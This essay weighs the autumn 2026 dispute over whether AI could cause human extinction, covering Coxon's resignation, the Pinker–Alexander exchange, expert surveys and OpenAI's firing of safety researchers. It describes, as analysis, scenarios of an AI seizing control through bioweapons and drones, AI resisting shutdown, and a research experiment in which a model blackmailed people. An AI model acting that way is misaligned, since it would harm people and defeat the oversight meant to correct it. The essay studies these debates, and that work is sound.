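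Evidence that others can check has a much larger effect on the estimate than anyone's word. Suppose the company that profits from alarm also publishes a list of serious flaws its model has found in software, and the software's developers confirm and repair them. If the company could produce such a list 80% of the time with a dangerous model and only 5% of the time with a harmless one, the list multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 16, raising the probability from 27% to 86%. Anthropic could offer something like this for Mythos, because the flaw in OpenBSD existed whether or not Anthropic profited from announcing it. Nobody can yet offer such evidence for the claim that AI will cause human extinction, which is why debate about that claim so often turns to the people making it.

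## The dispute of autumn 2026: Coxon, Pinker and Alexander

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. He had worked at the two leading AI companies for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt, saying that senior people, if anything, chose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear. The thread had more than 100 million views within days, and Coxon soon told Anderson Cooper on television that the human species might not be here in five years.

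### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon, and Benton called his account "broadly accurate".

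Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, was more guarded. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if they built one without more robust alignment. He wrote that most people could die in that case.

These statements make different claims, though news coverage tended to treat them as one. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger was talking about ten years. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic are afraid, but he did not endorse Coxon's timetable. If the risk he described were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the ten years, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, and less if the danger grows as AI improves. Christiano gave no date, and his prediction depends on companies building superintelligence before they know how to align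 it.

Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Fear marketing would be an odd way to sell shares, since he was telling investors that the company did not know how to control the product it hoped to build.

### Why so many people noticed

Similar warnings, including some from more senior people, had caused nothing like the same stir. Lichtenberg (2026) compares the numbers in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, an article for Fortune. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety, his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views in two days. In July, more than 1,100 employees of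 AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

Hubinger's support helped, and so did statements from politicians. Within about two days Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. But Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was that many Americans had come to dislike the AI industry for other reasons, which made them more willing to hear that it might kill them. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices.

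Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which economists call an information cascade. In a simple example, people post their opinions about AI one after another, and each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. If the first two people post that AI is dangerous, the third should go along with them even if his own hunch is that AI is safe, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after him is in the same position, so the next million posts add no information. The first two people will both be wrong 16% of the time, and when they are, everyone after them will repeat their mistake.

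Coxon's thread drew about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's, but this is no reason to think Coxon was more likely to be right, because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

### What Coxon could know

Marcus, a critic, gave the fairest assessment of Coxon, distinguishing what Coxon was in a position to know from what he was guessing. Marcus also defended Coxon against people who were trying to discredit him by calling him an entry-level employee or a Democratic operative.

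Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe. He worked with them and gave up his job to say what they believed, and colleagues who kept their jobs confirmed his account. He couldn't speak for everyone, and the colleagues who supported him in public were safety researchers, who are probably more worried than other staff. An anonymous poll of the staff would be better evidence. Still, it has become very hard to argue that people inside these companies are only pretending to be afraid.

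His experience is much less useful for judging whether AI will kill everyone. Marcus notes that Coxon had not spelled out an argument that it will, and that technical expertise doesn't make anyone an expert on how the rest of the world works. Paul Ehrlich had the same problem when he made predictions about farming.

Working in the industry might even make someone a worse judge. If Ball is right that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, AI company employees constantly hear it from people they respect, and people who find it ridiculous are less likely to apply for a job there. But the mostly academic researchers in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites were about as worried as people in the industry. That counts against Ball, though not decisively, because the academics have been reading the same arguments. An insider probably knows better than most people what next year's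 models will be able to do, but has no special knowledge of how hard it would be to kill eight billion people.

### Marcus on how everyone would die

Marcus's best argument is that nobody has properly explained how every human would die, even if one grants that machines want to take over, are superintelligent and cannot be unplugged. He adds that doomers are implicitly imagining a war between humans and machines but know nothing about how wars work. He considers the extinction scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds it weak and unconvincing.

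Killing all of humanity would be much harder than killing most of it, which helps his case. Suppose a thousand communities are so isolated that an attacker would have to attack each one separately. If each attack independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 1 in 23,000.

But an attacker who has already won can keep hunting survivors. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander co-wrote, the AI releases biological weapons and then sends drones to kill the people left in bunkers and submarines. By the time it attacks, it has covered the prairies with factories and nobody can stop it, so people have permanently lost control of their future before the first of them dies. Marcus therefore has a strong objection to predictions of extinction by 2030, but a much weaker one to the fear of permanently losing control, which doesn't require the AI to kill everyone.

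### A challenge to a duel

Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on 20 September because he was so annoyed by Pinker's social media posts about AI that month. Pinker declined six days later, arguing that formal debates reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides. He suggested betting on verifiable predictions instead. On 6 October, Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker's writing on the subject was "dishonorable" and duelling is illegal in California. Pinker answered on 23 November with an essay that takes most of an hour to read. Four days later he was the guest on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

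Part of the quarrel was personal. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker replied that he had never criticised Alexander publicly, and apologised for any unintended offence. But in remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he had accused the people who worry about AI of "a bad epistemic habit" shared with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Alexander is one of the best-known writers in both. It is legitimate to criticise how a group thinks, but it isn't surprising that a member took it personally.

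### Whether intelligence is one thing

Pinker's first argument in September was that doomers misunderstand intelligence by treating it as a single quantity and extrapolating from animals to dull humans to clever humans, and finally to an AI that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however clever it is.

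Alexander replied that he does not need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason for it to do so just short of human ability.

He also defended the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and nonhuman primates. The pattern seems to hold for AI too. The models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

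The comparison between generations of AI is weaker evidence for *g* than it looks. A newer model usually has more data and computing power than an older one, so nearly all its scores rise at once. Cars have become faster, safer and quieter since 1926, but nobody concludes that a single general factor explains these improvements and will eventually let cars fly. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on *g*, however. If every ability that matters keeps improving, for whatever reasons, AI will eventually surpass people at all of them.

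Pinker's point about observation is harder to answer. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard case that AI has no ceiling at human level. It cites programs that play the board game Go, which went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. But a Go program can learn by playing against itself, because the rules fully describe the game. Mathematics is similar. Alexander mentions that an OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is a major achievement, but the model did not have to wait for an experiment.

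In other subjects, progress depends on measurements that no amount of intelligence can replace. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a hundred times as accurate would let a forecaster predict about 13 days further ahead, and the next 13 days would require another hundredfold improvement. Richard Hanania, a political writer, had argued that intelligence has diminishing returns before he published *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, an email exchange with Pinker.

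These limits are a reason to doubt that an AI could gain godlike power by thinking for a weekend. They are less reassuring about an AI that simply knows more and works faster than the people trying to stop it. Such an AI could read everything humans have already learned by experiment, including about viruses, and run its own experiments.

Pinker held to his view in November. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in which the novelist referees the dispute, awards Pinker the point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. But Alexander's argument doesn't require intelligence to be an elixir. Pinker denies that intelligence is limitless, and Alexander claims only that AI will have more of it than we do, so both could easily be right.

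### Pinker's earlier predictions

Alexander says that Pinker has been making the same mistake since 2019, and that Pinker seems at each stage to have thought it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander's evidence for 2022 and 2023 supports a milder charge.

In 2022 Pinker and Alexander discussed GPT-3 at length with several other people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who described the discussion that June in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. By his account, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. But the question was whether some future version of GPT could do all the intellectual work that humans do. A person could answer no and still expect each version to be better than the last.

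In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening must also have been alive in the afternoon. "I doubt it will improve exponentially", he said. Taken literally, this expresses doubt only about how fast AI would improve.

The doubt was still a mistake. METR's time horizon has been growing exponentially, and later models easily solved the sort of puzzle that had amused the sceptics. Alexander exaggerates how wrong Pinker was, but he is right that Pinker expected too little. Alexander's better record makes him the better guide to what GPT-9 will be able to do, but it is not much use for predicting whether GPT-9 would harm anyone.

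### Whether a clever machine would want power

Pinker has mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Many animals evolved to fight over rank, but nobody has bred chatbots to compete for mates.

Commenters under the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that this misses the argument from instrumental convergence, which could give a machine a reason to seek power without enjoying it. The AI in *AI 2027* kills people without lust or ill will, more or less because they are in its way.

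One commenter also mentioned the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Pinker's argument relies on part of this thesis, that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate us. But the thesis also implies that such a machine need not care about us. The disagreement therefore narrows to whether developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend. According to Robbins's description of his letter, Alexander thinks a machine can end up with different goals. The incidents of 2026 give this view only limited support, because the agents were still trying to finish their assigned tasks.

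Pinker begins his list of preposterous scenarios with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses our bodies as raw material. Philosophers made the example deliberately silly to show that a harmless goal could have terrible consequences. Refuting it is easy and achieves little. But people who want the public to take a danger seriously could choose a better illustration.

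Like other critics, Pinker is reassured by AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity. According to Robbins, Alexander answers that people will hand these over, which would make the reassurance temporary. The AI in *AI 2027* waits until it has its own factories and solar panels before acting against people.

Alexander and Pinker also argued about whether AI can suffer. Alexander compared sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic, and Pinker called concern for the machine's suffering "depraved". The answer matters a great deal for how people should treat AI, but it hardly affects whether AI will kill them, because a machine can be dangerous without having feelings.

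### Chains of assumptions and invented numbers

In the 2023 remarks, Pinker complained that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Long chains do deserve suspicion, because a story with five steps, each at even odds, has only about a 3% chance of being true.

The usual defence is that AI could lead to disaster in many ways. Ten independent scenarios with a chance of about 3% each would give a 27% chance that at least one comes true, which is close to Alexander's own estimate. But the AI scenarios are not independent. Suppose all ten share two of their five steps, that AI becomes far more capable than people and that attempts to correct it fail. Then the total can't exceed 25%, however many scenarios anyone adds, and with these numbers it is about 18%. Pinker is therefore right to attack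 the shared assumptions, because doubt about one of them lowers the probability of every scenario, though he is wrong if he thinks that finding flaws in one scenario refutes the rest.

Alexander appeals to GPT-9 to reduce the number of steps in the argument. This works quite well for the claim that AI will surpass us, but it doesn't remove any of the steps between a machine that is cleverer than people and one that kills them.

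Pinker has an even lower opinion of the probabilities, which he calls "moods with decimal points". The economist Tim Harford reacted similarly to Hubinger's post. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks: if the question is so complicated, "why not just make up a number"? Narayanan and Kapoor have made the same complaint more carefully.

Calling a scenario preposterous is also an estimate, however, even without a number. If "preposterous" means less than one in a thousand, Pinker is claiming to know far more than someone who puts the risk at 25% and would not be very surprised by either outcome. Pinker could reply that most elaborate stories about the future deserve a probability that low until somebody gives a good reason to raise it. That seems right as a starting point, and it puts most of the burden of proof on Alexander. But the speed of AI progress and the behaviour of AI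 agents in 2026 are such reasons, and it is hard to see how anyone could look at them and stay at one in a thousand.

Axios suggests that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, whereas the public hears something like Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The public's reaction is reasonable, because a passenger should stay off the plane whether the one in ten comes from crash records or from ignorance. The source of the number matters more to the engineers, who can reduce their ignorance by running tests.

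### Where they agree and what could settle the rest

Despite the talk of duels, Robbins finds that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. But Alexander opposes a ban only while he has hope for alignment research, because he sees only two good futures, one in which that research succeeds and one in which minds smarter than ours are permanently banned.

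They differ more over the kind of regulation. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability works well for ordinary harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them, but it works badly for catastrophes. A company worth $2 trillion can't lose more than that however much damage it does, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue it. Limits on computing power avoid this problem, but they would also delay useful AI, needlessly if Pinker is right about the risk. The choice between the two remedies therefore depends on the factual questions, several of which evidence could help settle.

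| Disagreement | Would favour Alexander | Would favour Pinker |
|---|---|---|
| Whether abilities rise together | Among models built with equal computing power, the same ones come top on unrelated tasks | The order changes from task to task |
| Whether knowledge of the world holds AI back | AI speeds up biology and engineering about as much as mathematics | Mathematics races ahead while other sciences wait for experiments |
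| Whether AI acquires its own goals | A model pursues the same unrequested aim in unrelated tasks | Misbehaviour stays tied to the task in hand |
| Whether AI will go on needing people | Power stations and chip factories run for months without staff | They still need thousands of workers |

Pinker asked for bets on verifiable predictions, and any row of this table could supply one. A bet on extinction is harder to arrange because the winner could never collect, but the sceptic could pay first. Someone who sees a 25% chance of extinction by 2036 should be willing to take $100 from a sceptic now and promise to repay $133 plus interest in 2036, since he sees only a three-in-four chance that he will be alive to repay it. A sceptic who thinks the risk is close to zero should be glad to lend on those terms. The bet would show only that both of them meant what they said, but that would be useful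 in this dispute. It requires a date, and Pinker points out that Alexander has never given one.

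## Why expert warnings are dismissed

Each side of the AI dispute tends to attribute the other's beliefs to something other than evidence. Sceptics suspect that worried people have seen too many films or talk mostly to one another, while worried people suspect that sceptics haven't read the arguments or are afraid of looking foolish. Researchers have studied several of these explanations, though seldom in connection with AI.

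### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Many people who work on AI safety think their critics don't know the arguments they are rejecting. Severin Field looked for evidence of this in a 2025 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the results, which linked low familiarity with safety concepts to low concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

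Among respondents, 63% said they had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This argument, that AI systems with many different goals would tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources, is central to the case for concern. Respondents were also asked about "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who said they knew that term fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

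Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Alternatively, people who are already worried may seek out the research. Someone afraid of cancer probably knows more about tumours than his neighbours do, but his reading didn't cause the fear. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the worry or the knowledge came first.

The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The few safety researchers in the sample could have produced much of this correlation. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3. If the safety researchers also scored two points higher on familiarity, then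 with a typical spread of answers the correlation would be about −0.17 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

Many respondents had also evidently come across the idea of instrumental convergence without learning the term. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field also tested whether reading the arguments would change people's opinions. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned of dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading teaches less than a course would. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that sceptics will change their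 minds if someone explains the problem.

### Resemblance to science fiction

People have called warnings about AI science fiction at least since the 1960s films about murderous computers, and DuPont's chairman called the warning about the ozone layer science fiction too. There is some evidence that scientists resist an idea because it is dramatic. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes how geologists reacted in the 1980s to the claim that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. Many disliked the claim, even though no industry stood to lose money if it was true. One palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues would favour whichever explanation satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Most geologists now accept that the meteorite struck and played a large part in the extinction.

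Geologists, however, had a historical reason for caution that computer scientists don't have. Their field had grown up in opposition to biblical accounts of floods and other sudden catastrophes, so they associated such stories with bad science.

Nobody seems to have tested how much the resemblance to films harms warnings about AI. It might even help them, because people tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily picture it. Researchers could describe the same danger to two groups, with robots in one version and a fault in industrial software in the other, and compare how seriously each group took it.

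A danger's resemblance to science fiction is very weak evidence about whether it is real. Novelists choose disasters because they make good stories, and some of those disasters are possible. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and atomic bombs in 1914, and only the bombs were later built.

### The people who raised the alarm first

For years the extinction warning came mainly from a small community around San Francisco, many of whose members held no university position. Its best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is self-taught. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a 2026 gathering in Berkeley where Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, came to the stage on inline skates. Ladish told the audience that he starts conversations with strangers in bars and airports by saying that "we might all die".

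This probably puts some people off. The closest thing to evidence is Field's reading test, in which respondents found a passage by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, more convincing than the others. But the passages made different arguments, so Russell may have written the best one. A better test would present the same argument under two different names.

Listeners who can't check an argument themselves can reasonably consider the speaker's credentials, but not his personal eccentricities. Lack of credentials has also become a weaker objection, because the people giving these warnings include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have as good a claim to expertise in AI as anyone. A critic can still say that they have adopted a fringe idea, as brilliant scientists sometimes do, but he then has to explain what is wrong with the idea.

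### Who counts as an expert

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for how scientists draw a line between science and everything else. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) argues that drawing this line helps scientists gain authority and careers, deny both to "pseudoscientists", and protect their research from political interference.

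A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looks like an example from AI, although they don't describe it that way. They complain that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate about existential risk, and they call the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord "controversial academics". To raise the standard, they considered only papers listed in two academic databases, which left 81. They found many bold claims with little support, including definitions of dangerous AI that require it to become conscious or aware of its own mortality.

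These are good criticisms of those papers, but the reviewers' findings also depended on their choice of databases and search terms. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", which may never appear in a technical paper on why a model cheats at its task. Their point about consciousness doesn't affect the main argument about loss of control, which never relied on consciousness. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, though he has ridiculed people who worry about it.

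People worried about AI catastrophe also do boundary-work, by limiting who counts as an expert. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy's argument that AI researchers usually specialise in one branch of the subject and so are not automatically experts on safety. This is true, but it also gives people who are worried a reason to discount many sceptics. Field's test included the term "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's phrase for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Only 8% of respondents knew the term fairly well, but many of the others probably did not need to know it.

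Gieryn's concept of boundary-work describes how scientists draw lines between science and non-science. There is plenty of evidence that they do this, but the concept can't be used to judge whether a particular line is in the right place. Astronomers, for example, protect their jobs and reputations by keeping astrologers out of their departments, and they are right to keep them out. A fairer test is whether people apply the same standard to both sides. Anyone who ignores Yudkowsky because he publishes on blogs should also ignore a good many of his critics, who publish there too.

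### Calling the speaker hysterical

"Hysterical" comes from the Greek word for womb, and for centuries doctors diagnosed hysteria mainly in women. American psychiatrists dropped the diagnosis from their official manual in 1980, but people still use "hysterical" as an insult. Critics called Rachel Carson hysterical when she warned about pesticides in 1962.

Brysse and colleagues connect this to the way scientists judge each other. They cite the historian Margaret Rossiter, who found that people think of proper science as tough, impersonal and masculine. A scientist who sounds emotional may therefore seem unscientific, and a woman may lose credibility this way faster than a man. Brysse and colleagues raise this as a question for future research and did not measure whether women who warn about climate change get a worse reception. There seems to be no such study for AI either.

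In the AI dispute, critics have sometimes blamed fear on being male rather than female. Scott Alexander, for example, complained that Steven Pinker had spread the idea that people fear AI because they are men. An explanation based on sex can be made to fit any speaker, which is a good reason to distrust it.

Dismissing a warning as paranoia also assumes that the danger isn't real, which is the point in dispute. A man who thinks burglars are in his kitchen is paranoid only if nobody is there, so somebody has to check the kitchen before calling him paranoid. Saying that sceptics are "in denial" likewise assumes that the danger is real.

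### Party politics

Voters often judge a technical question by which party is worried about it. Climate change is the usual example. Brysse and colleagues described attacks on climate and ozone scientists in the conservative American press, but found no comparable case in which the left criticised scientists for not being dramatic enough.

By 2026, Americans had not split neatly along party lines over AI, so they could not work out what to think about it from their party membership. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Trump attacked "doomers", and David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. But Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right endorsed the same declaration on AI as Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left. In California, a Democrat wrote SB 1047, eight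 Democrats in Congress opposed it and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

Party politics therefore explains the dismissal of AI warnings less well than that of climate science, though this could change quickly. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI and civil rights nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, and that policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist.

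### Why experts may understate danger

Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists understate risks, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". The charge of alarmism assumes instead that experts exaggerate. They compared forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006.

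The IPCC's 2007 report shows how careful people can produce a low estimate. New observations had shown that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than computer models predicted. The IPCC had no reliable way to forecast this, so it estimated that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100 without including any future acceleration in ice flow, and clearly stated the omission. Even so, a reader who looked only at the numbers would have treated an unknown danger as if it were close to zero. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

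Fear of ridicule is one possible cause. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 an ozone hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to some Antarctic ones.

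Brysse and colleagues think that scientists' own values matter more than outside attacks. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion. Their statistical methods also usually guard more against reporting an effect that isn't there than against missing one that is. This rule makes sense for adding to scientific knowledge, where a mistaken claim can mislead others for years, but it is less suited to warning of danger, where missing a real threat can be worse than raising a false alarm.

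A critical blog post, *Science is the Shortcut* (2013), found only 11 comparisons in the study. The scientists had been accurate in five, too low in five and too high in one. If scientists were equally likely to err in either direction, at least five of six errors would be too low about 11% of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance. Several of the comparisons also concerned the same thing, sea level. The IPCC's 2007 report alone contained 2,744 findings, and a former IPCC chair said the mistakes people had found in it all seemed to make climate change look more serious.

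The blog's author reported that five days after the post appeared, he was asked to leave the editorial board of the journal that had published the study. There may have been other reasons, but scientists can apparently also suffer professionally for saying that the alarm is overdone.

The study is good evidence that scientists sometimes understate danger, but only weak evidence that they usually do. *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) mentions the opposing view that scientists who hold back preserve their credibility for when they need it.

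There are signs of the same reticence in AI. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement and Jacob Coxon both described people holding back in public. AI experts have also underestimated recent progress, but embarrassment is probably not the main reason, because many of their forecasts were survey answers not published under their names. A simple test for reticence would be to ask the same researchers for their p(doom) twice, once anonymously and once for publication.

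### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees of AI companies may risk more than their reputations by speaking out. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reports that OpenAI had asked staff to sign agreements, tied to their shares, not to criticise the company. After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these agreements. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to punish people who speak publicly about risks after other channels have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of the signatories were anonymous, which suggests that they feared retaliation.

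In October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said in a statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what the violations were (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'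 firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, says the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while the investigation was under way. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models easy to monitor. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

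Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's inbox, which she had been given for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has kept its evidence private and the researchers were defending themselves. The two accounts may not conflict much, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce that rule without wanting to silence anyone. But dismissing the man who talked to METR would be an effective way to discourage staff from talking to outside evaluators, if OpenAI wanted to do that.

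The dismissals could frighten other employees, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Those who don't know which conversation got Korbak fired may decide to have fewer conversations. The best remedy is for OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, as the letter asks. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in mid-November it announced agreements for METR and three other outside groups to work inside the company.

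The effect on staff may eventually be measurable. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development. If far fewer sign the next one, or if most signers ask to remain anonymous, that would be evidence of fear, though it could also mean that employees had changed their minds.

### Social reasons for being alarmed

The same kinds of explanation apply to people who give warnings. The AI researcher Andrew Ng lists several in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. Some are commercial, such as wanting to burden competitors with regulation. Others could affect people without a commercial interest. Ng says he has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. They may also feel obliged to stay consistent with a position they have taken publicly.

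Ng's explanation is plausible, but he offers only his own observations, and a person who grew more alarmed as AI improved would look much the same. The pressure to be consistent applies equally to someone who has spent ten years calling the danger science fiction. The dates forecast in *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier, which one would not expect if the forecasters felt bound by their earlier statements.

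Shared funding is easier to document. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money paid to train people who later worked in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the American government. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Critics quoted by Fortune (2024) blamed funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for what they saw as an excessive focus on the risks of human-level AI.

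Agreement among ten organisations is weaker evidence if they share a donor than if they are unconnected. It may still be some evidence, since a donor who is already convinced will look for people who agree with him, and they may have good reasons. The money could also bias people towards saying too little. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

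People in the field also know each other well. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. The three had started a joint paper before any of them was dismissed. They no doubt learned a lot from moving around, but when people at a company, its competitor, a government body and an independent tester all agree about a danger, they may have formed that opinion by talking to each other.

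Some of the public's alarm comes from paid promotion. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and then 1.6 million for a single video it paid someone else to make. The Future of Life Institute said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. A programme in Berkeley supported experienced video makers for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society.

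The video maker Drew Spartz said that a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from the research paper. It then got 10 million views. A viewer who saw only the title would have learned very little about how contrived the experiment was.

Paid videos are a good reason to be careful with polls of the public, but they hardly explain why experts are worried. Hinton is unlikely to have left Google because of them. Payment doesn't always buy agreement either. Hank Green, whose science channel carried an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Industry-funded political groups are also paying to spread the opposite message.

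### How much weight a consensus deserves

If every worried researcher had got their fear from films, friends and donors, their number would not be evidence that AI was dangerous or that it was safe, and we would have to assess the arguments themselves. In the same way, if someone believes it will rain because a coin landed heads, his belief gives you no reason to expect rain or to leave your umbrella at home. Likewise, if every sceptic were merely afraid of looking foolish, that would not show that AI was dangerous.

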